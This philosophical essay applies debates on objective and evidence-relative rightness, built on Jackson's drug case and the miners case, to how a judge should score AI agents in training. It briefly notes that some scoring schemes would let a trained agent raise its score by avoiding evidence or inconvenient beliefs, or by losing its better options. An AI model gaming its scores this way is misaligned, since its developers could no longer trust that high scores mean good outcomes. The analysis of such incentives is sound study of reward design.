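# Objective and Evidence-Relative Rightness in Training Agents Against an Omniscient Standard

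## The question and the two cases it starts from

Objective and evidence-relative rightness are two standards that moral philosophers use to judge an act. An act is objectively right if it is the best one available given all the facts, including facts the agent couldn't have known. It is right in the evidence-relative sense if it is the best one given what the agent's evidence supports. Much of the time a careful agent satisfies both standards. Philosophers argue over the cases where it can't, and those cases also bear on how to score an AI agent in training when the judge knows more than the agent does.

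A bounded agent has limited information and computing power. A fully informed, or omniscient, judge is a real or imagined evaluator who knows every fact that bears on the agent's choice. Training a bounded agent to do what such a judge would prefer can mean at least four things, and an agent that reasons without error can do well on one reading and badly on another.

### Jill's three drugs

Frank Jackson published the best-known case in 1991, and Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a physician treating John for a skin complaint that is fairly minor but still worth treating. She can prescribe any one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably bring him relief, though not a full cure. Of the other two, B and C, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson says she should prescribe A.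 According to Mason, almost all commentators agree, though a few objectivists think she should prescribe whichever drug is the cure.

Jackson attached no numbers to the outcomes, but numbers make the structure easier to see. Suppose a cure is worth 10, relief 4 and death −100, and that drug A is certain to bring relief. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Jill's evidence does not favor B over C, so each has an even chance of being the cure.

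| Jill prescribes | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drug B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

For drug B the sum is half of 10 plus half of −100, which is −45, and the sum for drug C is the same. On these values, Jill would have to be almost 95 percent sure that B was the cure for prescribing it to be the better choice. But −100 is a mild value for a death compared with a skin complaint. If death were valued at −1,000, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure.

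The objectively best act is to prescribe whichever of drugs B and C is the cure. Jill therefore knows before she writes the prescription that drug A is not the objectively best choice, but she does not know this about B or C. As Mason reports it, Jackson's conclusion is that Jill should prescribe A even though she knows that doing so is objectively wrong.

Jill's case differs from ordinary bad luck. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, mention a slot machine that is about to pay out. A gambler who walks away because the odds are poor misses the objectively best act without knowing it, and it is natural to describe the decision as a sensible but failed attempt at the best act. Jill's decision doesn't fit that description, because A has zero probability of being the objectively best act, while B and C each have a probability of one half. If she aimed for the act most likely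 to be objectively right, she would pick B or C at random and kill half of the patients in John's position.

### The miners

The second case has the same structure but uses lives instead of invented values. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes it from an unpublished manuscript by Derek Parfit, who credited a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and only the miner lowest in the shaft dies.

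| The rescuers block | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shaft | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The expected numbers again assume even odds. Blocking neither shaft, like Jill's drug A, is a safe option, meaning an act that the agent knows is not the best available but that avoids the worst outcome. Blocking one shaft would save more lives on average than blocking neither only if the rescuers were more than 90 percent sure where the miners were. Some later versions have a hundred miners and a safe option that saves ninety, but the reasoning is the same.

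Muñoz and Spencer also argue that the rescuers know with certainty one thing the objective standard requires of them, and still should not do it. The rescuers know that, objectively, either they ought to block shaft A or they ought to block shaft B, so either way they ought to block a shaft. That last step assumes that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, you ought to do the other as well. Some philosophers reject this principle, but Muñoz and Spencer argue that the usual counterexamples don't apply to this case, and they seem right about that. An omniscient adviser who told the rescuers only that they ought to block a shaft would be telling the truth, but if they obeyed by guessing which one, they would cut the expected number of survivors from nine to five.

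### Three standards

Kolodny and MacFarlane define the objective standard by the best choice available "in light of all the facts, known and unknown." As a rule of thumb for applying it, they suggest considering what an omniscient being would advise. Parfit called this standard "fact-relative." Mason and others call the evidence-relative standard "prospective." Under a third, belief-relative standard, an act is right if it is best given what the agent believes, however poorly supported those beliefs are.

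Jill's case can separate all three. Suppose that B is the cure, and that Jill, on no evidence at all, has become convinced that it is C. By the objective standard she ought to prescribe B. By the evidence-relative standard she ought to prescribe A, because her hunch gives her no reason to move off even odds. By the belief-relative standard she ought to prescribe C, and John dies. (The word "subjective" causes trouble in this literature. Mason keeps it for an agent's actual beliefs. Kolodny and MacFarlane use it for what the agent knows, and Muñoz and Spencer consider only agents whose beliefs are reasonable to begin with.)

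The evidence-relative standard is harder to define than it looks. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes Parfit's definition, on which an act is wrong in this sense if it would be wrong supposing that we believed what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs were true. Kiesewetter (2012) points out in a note to *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* that Parfit's own miners case is a counterexample. The rescuers believe that the miners are in one shaft or the other, with equal chances. They are not mistaken about anything, so supposing their beliefs to be true changes nothing, and blocking neither shaft is still wrong by the facts. A workable definition has to weigh the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, as expected value does in the tables above.

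Expected value may not be the only acceptable way to weigh the possible outcomes. Mason allows that morality might sometimes favor guarding against the worst outcome, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The two cases don't depend on settling this, because Drug A and blocking neither shaft each have both the highest expected value and the least bad worst outcome of the three options available.

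A second difficulty is how well the agent has to reason from its evidence. Mason considers full rationality too demanding a standard for real agents, so she asks what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. The choice matters for any agent with limited computing power. In a variation on one of her examples, the journals in Jill's office contain enough data to identify the cure, but no practicing physician could finish the necessary analysis before John needed treatment. A perfect reasoner with those journals would prescribe B, but a reasonable physician would prescribe A and would be right to do so on Mason's version of the standard.

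### What a judge may be asked

Mason, Kolodny and MacFarlane, and the others write about people, so applying their cases to the training of machines extends their arguments. To train an agent by scores, a developer puts it in a situation, lets it act, and has a judge, either a person or a program, give the result a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that acts with high scores become more likely in similar situations. This cycle repeats, often a great many times, and produces a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes.

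A policy can use only what the agent observes. Suppose Jill treats a hundred patients like John, and chance decides for each one whether B or C is the cure. The policy "always prescribe A" earns 400 points in total. "Always prescribe B" leads to about fifty cures and fifty deaths, for roughly −4,500 points. An omniscient physician would always prescribe the cure and earn 1,000 points, but Jill cannot have that policy, because nothing she sees distinguishes the patients B would cure from those it would kill.

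Suppose that B is the cure for one patient, that Jill has prescribed A, and that a fully informed judge is watching. The developer wants to know whether Jill did what the judge would prefer, and could ask the judge this in several ways.

The developer might mark Jill's choice right or wrong by whether it was the best act. This is a verdict score, which records only whether the act was the best or correct one. B was the best act, so Jill's choice of A is marked wrong. Choosing C would have received the same mark.

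Or the developer might score how good the outcome was, giving 4 for drug A where B would have earned 10 and C −100. The difference between such a score and a verdict matters a good deal for decisions under uncertainty. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's observation that objective verdicts give at most a ranking of the sure outcomes, while the sensible choice under uncertainty also depends on how far apart those outcomes are. Their example is a driver at a blind intersection, who should slow down if the unlikely hazard is a collision but perhaps not if it is a mud puddle. The same is true in Jill's case if the bad drug causes a mild rash worth −1 instead of death. Cure still ranks above relief and relief above harm, so the judge's verdict in each state of the world is unchanged. But B and C now each have an expected value of 4.5, which makes gambling on either better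 than choosing drug A, which is worth 4.

The developer could instead ask what the judge would do in Jill's place, and train her to copy it. The answer would then be an act rather than a number. But "in Jill's place" is ambiguous, because a judge who kept all their knowledge would prescribe B, while one who set it aside would prescribe A.

Finally, the developer might ask whether the act was reasonable given what Jill knew. Prescribing A was reasonable, while prescribing B would not have been, even though B would have cured the patient. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, defends the equivalent judgment about the rescuers. He argues that if they block shaft A on a guess and then learn that the miners were inside it, the natural reaction is still that they took an irresponsible risk and acted wrongly. He agrees that saving all ten would be the best outcome but denies that this settles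 what the rescuers ought to have done.

With B as the cure, the judge's answers for each drug Jill might have prescribed are as follows.

| Question put to the judge | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the best act? (verdict score) | No | Yes | No |
| How good was the outcome? (amount score) | 4 | 10 | −100 |
| Is it what the judge, knowing the facts, would do? (copying) | No | Yes | No |
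| Was it reasonable given what Jill knew? | Yes | No | No |

"What the judge would prefer" could mean any of these rows. If C had been the cure, the entries for B and C would trade places in every row except the last. The last row would not change because Jill's evidence would have been the same.

An omniscient judge could help Jill by telling her the answer before she acts. In one of Kolodny and MacFarlane's dialogues, an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuer to block shaft A. A rescuer who has reason to trust the adviser now has better evidence and should act on it. A score, however, arrives after the act, too late to help the patient already treated. If nothing observable distinguishes the patients whom B would cure, the score can't identify the cure for the next patient either.

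A judge can disagree with the agent without being omniscient. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a second adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. This adviser can see that leaving both shafts open will seal off shaft A and flood B, that blocking B will send all the water into A, and that blocking A will split the water between the shafts and kill one miner, whichever shaft they are in. The rescuers' evidence favors blocking neither shaft, while the adviser's favors blocking A, which is certain to save nine. Given all the facts, the best act is to block neither shaft if the miners are in A, and to block B if they are in B. A developer who scored the rescuers by this adviser's opinion would be using neither the objective standard nor the evidence the rescuers had.

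## The case for scoring by the facts

Objectivism holds that the objective standard alone settles whether an act is right or wrong. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) describes it as the claim that only facts about how the world actually is, not facts about how it seems to the agent, can make an act wrong.

In his example, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by turning on the light. Chen has every reason to think that nothing else will happen, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty innocent people if she flips it. An objectivist says that flipping the switch is wrong, but that Chen isn't to blame for it. Graham adds that she would be to blame if she refused, because as far as she can tell she would be denying Gomez an easy, harmless favor. He compares flipping the switch to leaving a cloakroom with someone else's identical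 jacket by mistake. The person has taken what isn't theirs, but nobody could reasonably be indignant about it.

Graham traces this separation of wrongness from blame to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). W. D. Ross also held the objective view in *The Right and the Good* (1930) but later rejected it, as Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. According to Kiesewetter's *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the view for decades before narrowing it to facts that some human being has or could have.

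Graham argues that a conscientious person who asks "What would be wrong for me to do?" is asking one question, to which objectivists and their opponents give competing answers. He therefore rejects the view that "wrong" has two senses and that each side is right about its own. A developer has a similar reason to choose between the standards, since a training algorithm of the kind described above needs a single number for each act.

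### The argument from advice

Suppose Jill asks a colleague what to do, and the colleague, who knows that C is the cure, says, "You ought to give C." That seems to answer her question correctly. But if what she ought to do depends only on the evidence she already has, the answer is false, and the true answer is "give A," which she could have worked out alone. Similarly, rescuers who ask which shaft to block want to know which shaft the miners are in, not a summary of their own evidence. Objectivists have a simple explanation for this: such questions are about the facts.

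Graham's earlier defense of objectivism (2010) draws on what people say after they learn something new. As Mason describes the argument, we take new information to reveal what our obligations were from the start. Jurors who discover that somebody framed the man they convicted may say that they should not have convicted him, even if all the evidence at the trial pointed to his guilt. Mason replies that ordinary speech also supports the opposite view, since Jill could just as naturally say that she did what she ought to have done. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, adds that if Jill were told afterward that B was the cure, she might well say that she should have prescribed B, but she would hardly say that she violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. Spelman seems right, which makes "should have" weak evidence for an objective obligation.

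The argument from advice is harder to dismiss, and Kiesewetter, who opposes objectivism, discusses it at length. He rejects two easy replies. The first is that the colleague's statement is false when spoken but becomes true once Jill hears it, much as "You want to go left at the light" is not literally true of a driver who doesn't know the way. He rejects this reply because it reduces advice to a figure of speech. The second is that the colleague means only that C is best on the colleague's own evidence. But then the two are discussing different questions, and Jill could not sensibly reply, "You're right, I was mistaken."

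Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence she has at noon, even if she asks the question at nine. By noon the colleague will have told her about C, so "You ought to give C" is already true at nine. This also explains why Jill should say "I don't know what I ought to do" rather than "I ought to give A" if she knows that somebody in the room can identify the cure.

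Kiesewetter allows that an adviser's bare statement may be evidence enough, so the colleague doesn't need to explain the pharmacology. Whether it is enough depends on how far Jill has reason to trust it. On the values assumed earlier, she must be almost 95 percent sure that a drug is the cure before she prescribes it in place of A. If she has good grounds for only 90 percent confidence in her colleague's word, C has an expected value of −1 against 4 for A. In that case, the colleague knows that C is the cure but, on Kiesewetter's account, says something false by telling her to give it.

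Kiesewetter accepts this kind of result. If Jill's distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because a person using the available evidence properly would have believed the colleague. If her distrust is reasonable, or if the colleague is out of earshot, she ought to give A, and Kiesewetter thinks the colleague should agree on reflection. A harder case for his account is a bystander who knows the cure and chooses to keep it secret, since that bystander could truthfully tell Jill "You ought to give A." Kiesewetter says the remark is misleading because it suggests that the bystander is drawing on the best information they could give her, while an objectivist will say it is false.

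But the advice argument also causes trouble for objectivism. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book, points out that people with somewhat better evidence, but not all the facts, also tell others what they "ought" to do. One example is the adviser in the earlier variation on the miners case, who doesn't know where the miners are but knows that the water will not behave as the rescuers expect. Blocking shaft A would kill one miner and save nine, whichever shaft they are in, so "You ought to block A" is good advice. By the objective standard it is false, because leaving both shafts open would save all ten if the miners are in A, and blocking B would save all ten if they are in B. The argument from advice therefore supports the claim that people who ask what to do want better evidence than they have, but it gives no special support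 to a standard that uses every fact.

Kiesewetter concedes a point that objectivists can use, which is that the colleague's information does not, strictly speaking, help Jill find out what she ought to do. On his view, she would have had a correct answer, A, even if nobody had told her anything, and the information only replaces it with a different correct answer. He thinks the information instead helps her with what she cares about, including John's health, which depends on what the drugs actually do.

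### Feldman and Graham on the drug case

Almost everyone thinks Jill should prescribe A, but under the objective standard, doing so is wrong. Fred Feldman accepts this result. In 1986 he discussed a case with the same structure and, as Mason reports, insisted that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Objectivists often add that Jill would deserve blame for risking John's life. The remaining objection is that Feldman's answer gives her no guidance, which Jackson made into an argument for the evidence-relative standard. Feldman later added an account of subjective rightness to his theory.

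According to Spelman, Graham agreed in 2010 that Jill should prescribe A, but called this a pragmatic "should" with no bearing on her moral obligations. That is hard to believe, because the reason to avoid B and C is that either might kill a patient, and it is difficult to think of a more clearly moral reason. In later work he treats the reason as moral, saying that a conscientious agent will knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid risking a much graver one.

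This works only if wrongness comes in degrees, and the abstract of *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* confirms that Graham's defense relies on that. The agent also has to know how much worse one wrong is than another, not just how they rank. *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* explains why with a version of Regan's case. One act is a very minor wrong in either of two equally likely states of the world, while each of the others is right in one state and a major wrong in the other. The safe act carries less expected wrongness only if a major wrong is more than twice as bad as a minor one. If all wrongs counted the same, the agent would do better to gamble, since the safe act is certain to be wrong and each of the others has an even chance of being right.

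One way to measure an act's wrongness is by how far its outcome falls short of the best available. Graham may not use this measure, since he doesn't assume that morality is only about producing good outcomes, but it shows how his answer could work. With a cure worth 10, relief 4 and death −100, the shortfalls are as follows.

| Jill prescribes | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected shortfall |
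|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drug B | 0 | 110 | 55 |
| Drug C | 110 | 0 | 55 |

Drug A has the smallest expected shortfall and, as shown earlier, the highest expected value. The two measures must agree because the best available outcome is worth 10 whichever drug is the cure, so each drug's expected shortfall is 10 minus its expected value. In the earlier variation where the bad drug causes only a rash, both measures favor gambling, which has an expected shortfall of 5.5, compared with 6 for drug A. An objectivist who measures wrongness by shortfall can therefore tell Jill to prescribe A in the original case while still holding that A is wrong.

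*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* raises two doubts about this. The first is that people don't usually speak of right and wrong as matters of degree, and it would be more natural to call some outcomes or choices objectively preferable to others. The second is that avoiding wrongdoing is the wrong aim. Suppose you will soon be able to help someone a lot, a little or not at all, and you will probably choose, wrongly, to help only a little. If you lost all ability to help, through no fault of your own, you would avoid that wrong, but no conscientious person would welcome the loss.

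If Jill's hospital runs out of both B and C, drug A becomes the best act available and its shortfall drops from 6 to 0, even though John's outcome is still worth 4. A developer who scored an agent by its shortfall from the best available act would therefore reward it for losing its better options. The amount score described above avoids this problem because it scores the outcome itself.

### What a developer gains

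None of these philosophers was writing about training, but their arguments give a developer some good reasons to score by the facts. The simplest is that the developer cares about the facts. Someone building a medical agent wants patients to recover, and cares about sound reasoning largely because it makes recovery more likely. Even Mason, who argues against objectivism, says that better information leads to better outcomes and that this fully explains its value.

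Scoring by the facts also removes a reason for the agent to stay ignorant. Kiesewetter imagines Jill on the evening before her decision, when a night of research would show her that C is the cure. If a judge asks only whether her prescription fits the evidence she has in the morning, she gets full marks whether she skips the research and prescribes A or does it and prescribes C. She gains nothing by doing the research, and if it is any burden she would do better to avoid it. Kiesewetter notes that on such a view she might even destroy evidence to make her decision easier. A judge who scores the outcome gives her 4 points for A and 10 for C, so doing the research raises her score by 6 points.

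Kiesewetter repairs the evidence-relative standard by making what Jill ought to do tomorrow depend on the evidence she would have if she spent the night looking for it as she ought to. This removes most of the reward for ignorance, but the judge now has to work out what research Jill should have done and what it would have shown. In another of Kiesewetter's examples, the medical journals contain nothing useful, but a former colleague whom Jill has no reason to call has just discovered the answer. Jill is not at fault for missing it, so she still ought to prescribe A. A judge who scores by the facts can record 4 points without considering any of this.

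A judge who knows all the facts also can't be misled by appearances. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, mentions an extremely good liar, whose actions people may not know enough to judge correctly. Real judges can be fooled, but a developer who accepts objectivism at least knows that giving them more of the facts would improve their judgments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, published in 2004, has a similar appeal. It is a proposal for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people actually want them to have. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. His proposal concerns the AI's goals, not how to score acts in training, but it too gives people's better-informed preferences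 authority over their current ones.

### Predicting an omniscient judge

An agent with limited information has to predict what better-informed people would want before it can act on their wishes. Philosophers have argued over a similar problem in ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth defended in a well-known 1952 paper. As Kawall explains the theory, an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer's approval makes the act right, rather than just identifying it as right. Firth and many later defenders took the observer to be omniscient.

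The standard objection is that finite minds can't know how an omniscient observer would react. Linda Zagzebski, whom Kawall quotes, says it is hard to imagine being omniscient, let alone how we would then respond. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, setting out what he takes to be Hume's concerns, says that an ideal observer would consider subtle and distant effects that no human knows about. If people can't anticipate the observer's reactions, they can't use them as a common standard for judging one another or deciding what to do.

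Kawall replies that we can predict a reaction without sharing the point of view behind it, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. Nor do we need certainty, since most philosophers now accept that a person can know something without being certain of it. Anyone who understands that an act involves torture can predict that an ideal observer would disapprove. Kawall also suggests learning from people of unusual moral insight, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and spent her life helping the poor. He sees no reason to believe that an ideal observer's opinion of a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible, and good people like Day don't treat such facts as relevant.

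This is a convincing reply to the worry that an omniscient being's values would be mysterious, but Jill's problem is that she doesn't know which drug is the cure. She already knows the judge's values, at least as far as they matter here: a cure is better than relief, and relief is much better than death. Neither a wiser physician nor Dorothy Day could identify the cure from the same evidence.

Jill can predict with certainty that the judge would reject A, but she has only even odds of guessing whether it would choose B or C. If she acted only on the prediction she is certain of, she would be risking her patients' lives on a guess. So an agent has to be able to predict the reactions that its choice depends on. It isn't enough to be right about most of a judge's reactions, or even to be certain of some of them.

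Kawall admits that his reply has limits, because some acts have consequences that nobody could foresee and some people hide their motives too well for others to detect. He expects such cases to be uncommon in everyday life, but a developer can't assume that they will be uncommon in the work an agent is trained to do. For these cases, Kawall distinguishes right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it is appropriate given the limits of the agent's knowledge and the agent isn't to blame for those limits. He suggests tying praise and blame to justification. In his example, a lunatic tries to poison a village by putting fluoride in its water, but happens to add the ideal amount and gives everyone stronger teeth. The act is right, and a judge who scored only the outcome would give the lunatic high marks, but he deserves no praise.

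According to Kawall, an ideal observer can judge an act both by the facts and by the agent's evidence. The observer would see that prescribing A is not the right act for Jill but could still approve of it as justified. Jill can predict that approval because it depends on evidence she already has, but a judge who gives it is applying the evidence-relative standard.

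## The case for scoring by the evidence

Jackson used Jill's case to argue against objectivism. His argument has four steps.

1. Jill ought to prescribe drug A.
2. She knows that A is not the objectively best act.
3. So what an agent ought to do is not always the objectively best act.
4. Nor is it always the act most likely to be objectively best, which in her case would be B or C.

Feldman (2006) notes in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that Jill's case therefore also rules out the advice to do whatever the evidence suggests will turn out best.

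Jackson also explained where he thought objectivism goes wrong. In a passage that Mason quotes, he wrote that an act's having the best results is not in itself a guide to action, because a guide must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. He thought ethics needs "a story from the inside of an agent." Jill doesn't know that B is the cure, so she can't act on that fact, but she can act on the fact that her evidence favors neither B nor C.

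Kiesewetter thinks objectivism would lead Jill to gamble with John's life, which is worse than leaving her without guidance. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If Jill is a convinced objectivist, she believes she ought not to prescribe A, since prescribing it would rule out the best act. To be rational, she would then have to choose between B and C, taking an even risk of killing John to cure a skin complaint. Thomson's narrower view, which counts only humanly available facts, has the same problem, because a doctor who knew that somebody had identified the cure but could not find out who would also have to gamble.

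### The conscientious physician

Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), centers his case for the evidence-relative standard on a similar link between belief and choice. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) sets out Zimmerman's reasoning. He says the "ought" in dispute is the one a morally conscientious person has in mind when she asks what she ought to do, and such a person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. In his version of Jill's case, a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, and death −100, while giving no drug, which leaves John permanently incurable, is worth 0. The safe drug has an expected value of 40, and each risky drug has an expected value of −25. A conscientious Jill would give the safe drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one. Since she would not deliberately do wrong, Zimmerman concludes that giving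 it can't be wrong and that objectivism must be false.

Zimmerman also rejects the suggestion that Jill objectively ought to do one thing and subjectively ought to do another, because two answers would not settle her question about what to do.

Graham responds to the drug case by rejecting Zimmerman's premise outright, holding that a conscientious agent will knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid risking a great one. Smith attacks the premise differently, starting from Zimmerman's concession that a conscientious person may *risk* doing wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.98 percent likely that objectivism is true. She should still give the safe drug, although she is 99.98 percent likely to be acting wrongly. The same holds at 99.998 percent. It is hard to think of a good reason why conscience would permit an act that is almost certainly wrong but forbid one that is certainly wrong.

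Mason defends the evidence-relative standard but doesn't think any of these arguments establishes it. Jackson's example alone persuades only people who already share his reaction to it. Appealing to the conscientious person doesn't help, because such a person hopes to do both what is actually best and what is rational. Both standards can also fail to give guidance. "Do what a reasonable agent would do on this evidence" is little use to someone who isn't reasonable enough to work out what that would be.

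### Risk as part of rightness

Mason's own argument starts from a difference between goodness and rightness. Goodness belongs to outcomes, so a cure for John is better than mere relief, no matter who treats him. Rightness belongs to acts, and it can depend on the agent's position. If a child is drowning, a strong swimmer on the bank should do something different from a person who can only shout for help. An agent's position includes what she knows. So if acts are right because of the good they do, and an agent is unsure how much good each would do, the right act is the one that best balances the possible good against the risk of harm. This is what Mason means by saying that morality requires us to build uncertainty into our ranking of options.

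The argument depends on the claim that it matters how much good an act does, not only whether it does the most good possible. Mason calls the opposite view "bestness fetishism" and illustrates it with a tennis player who has three strategies. Strategy A will earn her a lot of points but lose the match. Of B and C, one will bring a resounding victory and the other a heavy defeat, but she can't tell which is which. If only winning counts, she should gamble on B or C. Medicine is different, because a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one.

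Mason's other comparison resembles training an agent, although her subject is ethics. In it, a company uses computer programs to make investments, and its directors care only about money. They would ask for programs that pick the investments with the best prospects on the available data. She says it would be irrational to want a program that acted only when the greatest possible gain was certain, or one that always picked the investment most likely to yield that gain. She is surely right about how the program should choose. But the directors would probably judge it by its profits, so the comparison doesn't show that they should also score it by the evidence.

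Mason accepts that her argument has a limit. Suppose an agent must press one of three buttons. The first will kill one person. One of the other two will kill a thousand people and the other will kill nobody, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Someone who treats "do not kill" as absolute, and won't weigh one death against a thousand, can't rank the first button as a sensible compromise. Mason thinks such a view simply can't provide guidance here, just as a cake recipe can't help a cook who has no eggs. A developer who puts numbers on outcomes has already accepted that they can be weighed, but a developer who relies on a flat prohibition faces the same problem whenever the agent can't tell which act would break it.

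Mason would keep the objective standard, but she would call the act it picks out "best" instead of "right," and she thinks the notion is useful mainly for learning. For example, if Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, it is useful for her to note that B would have been better for John.

### Three ingredients

"Best given the evidence" can mean several things. Mason distinguishes the agent's beliefs about her situation, the probabilities she assigns to outcomes, and the values she places on them. A judge could use the agent's own version of each, or the version a reasonable agent would hold. For values, Mason adds a third option, the correct values, if there are any. A judge could also use true beliefs or correct probabilities. Feldman discusses a proposal by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies that ranks acts by the objective chances of their outcomes, whether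 or not anybody knows those chances.

The choice of standard can change whether a single act counts as right or wrong. Suppose that drug C is out of stock and Jill prescribes B, which might cure John or kill him, instead of A, which would certainly bring relief. As before, a cure is worth 10 and relief 4.

Jill believes that John's kidneys are healthy, that B cures 98 percent of such patients and kills the rest, and that a death is worth −100. A reasonable physician would disagree with her about all three. John's chart records a kidney disease that would make B certain to kill him. The published trial found a cure rate of 90 percent in patients with healthy kidneys. A reasonable value for a death, relative to a skin complaint, is about −1,000. In fact, the chart belongs to another patient, and John's kidneys are healthy. The trial's cure rate was also low by chance, and the true chance of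 a cure is 99.9 percent. Assume that −1,000 is also the correct value.

| Ingredients used | Chance that B cures John | Value of death | Expected value of B | Better than A (4)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Jill's own | 98% | −100 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Jill's own, but a reasonable belief about his kidneys | 0% | −100 | −100 | No |
| Jill's own, but a reasonable probability | 90% | −100 | −1 | No |
| Jill's own, but a reasonable value for death | 98% | −1,000 | −10.2 | No |
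| All correct | 99.9% | −1,000 | 8.99 | Yes |

Even the last row is not quite the objective standard. If John is the one patient in a thousand whom B kills, prescribing B was objectively wrong, however good the odds were.

According to Mason, Jackson appears to combine the agent's actual beliefs with reasonable probabilities and correct values. Mason prefers the reasonable version of all three, because an agent's actual beliefs could be crazy. Spelman, by contrast, argues that a main reason for rejecting objectivism, its failure to make unreasonable risks wrong, is also a reason to move from the agent's evidence to the agent's beliefs. He accepts the consequences, including that Hitler acted permissibly in ordering genocide if he believed it was best. Zimmerman thinks that consequence refutes the view, and most readers will probably agree. Kiesewetter raises a point that matters more practically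 to developers: a person judged by her own beliefs can escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it. An agent trained on such judgments could raise its score in the same way.

### When the best-supported act is hidden

Jackson objected that Jill can't tell which act objectivism requires. But an agent may also be unable to tell which act its evidence supports, and for an agent with limited computing power this is the most serious objection to the evidence-relative standard.

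Smith models a case on Jill's. A physician named Harry has a patient, Renee, with a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated or prescribe treatment F or treatment G. Renee might be cured whichever he chooses, but she might lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he prescribes F, or her right hand if he prescribes G. Smith assigns these worst outcomes values of −30, −110 and −160 respectively. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value.

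Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would do nothing anyway, following the minimax rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He would knowingly do what is wrong by the evidence-relative standard, just as Jill knowingly does what objectivists call wrong. If Jill's case refutes objectivism, then by the same reasoning Harry's refutes Zimmerman's view and makes minimax the true account of obligation. Smith calls that conclusion wild and says the form of argument is at fault. An agent with even less information than Harry might need yet another rule, which would then replace minimax.

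Harry's choice is less obvious than Jill's. Jill knows that her gamble has terrible odds, whereas Harry doesn't know how likely the injuries are and has reason to believe that at least one treatment is better on balance than none. Smith supplies figures that the colleague might have in mind. They give Renee a 90 percent chance of losing the use of her foot if Harry does nothing, and a 1 percent chance of losing the use of her left hand if he tries F. The expected values are −24 for doing nothing and 7 for F. Harry doesn't know these figures, but trying F wouldn't be foolish.

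Mason offers a cleaner version, in which Jill has one treatment that will probably make her patient lose a foot and two others, one of which will cure him and the other kill him. Jill can't work out which is which, but she knows that a more reasonable physician could do so from the same evidence. So she knows that the first treatment is not the best one on her evidence, but she clearly shouldn't gamble on either of the other two. Mason agrees that this is a case of Jackson's kind against her own view.

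Zimmerman responds that Jill or Harry ought to do whatever is best on the evidence, whether or not they can discover what that is. Smith objects that nobody would have thought of replacing the objective standard if agents could always apply it. Mason responds that both standards specify a goal, and that a goal can be correct even if some agents can't see how to reach it. She can say this because her own argument never relied on guidance. Anyone who rejected objectivism because it gave Jill no guidance is in a much weaker position to make this reply.

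### Millions of alternatives and too little time

Some utilitarians turned to expected value because nobody can know all the consequences of an act. Feldman replies that expected value is even harder to work out, and that Jill's patient would die before she finished the calculation. She would first have to list her alternatives. A website Feldman consulted showed at least 24,000 drugs available by prescription in the United States, and different doses and combinations bring the number of alternatives into the millions. For each alternative, she would have to list every way the world might go afterward, assign each a value and a probability, multiply the two, and add up the results.

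Defenders of expected value usually answer that rough estimates are good enough. J. J. C. Smart said in 1973 that people who lack precise methods must use imprecise ones. Feldman thinks this answer removes the reason for switching from actual results to expected value. If guesses and coin tosses are acceptable for finding the act with the highest expected value, they should be just as acceptable for finding the act with the best actual results.

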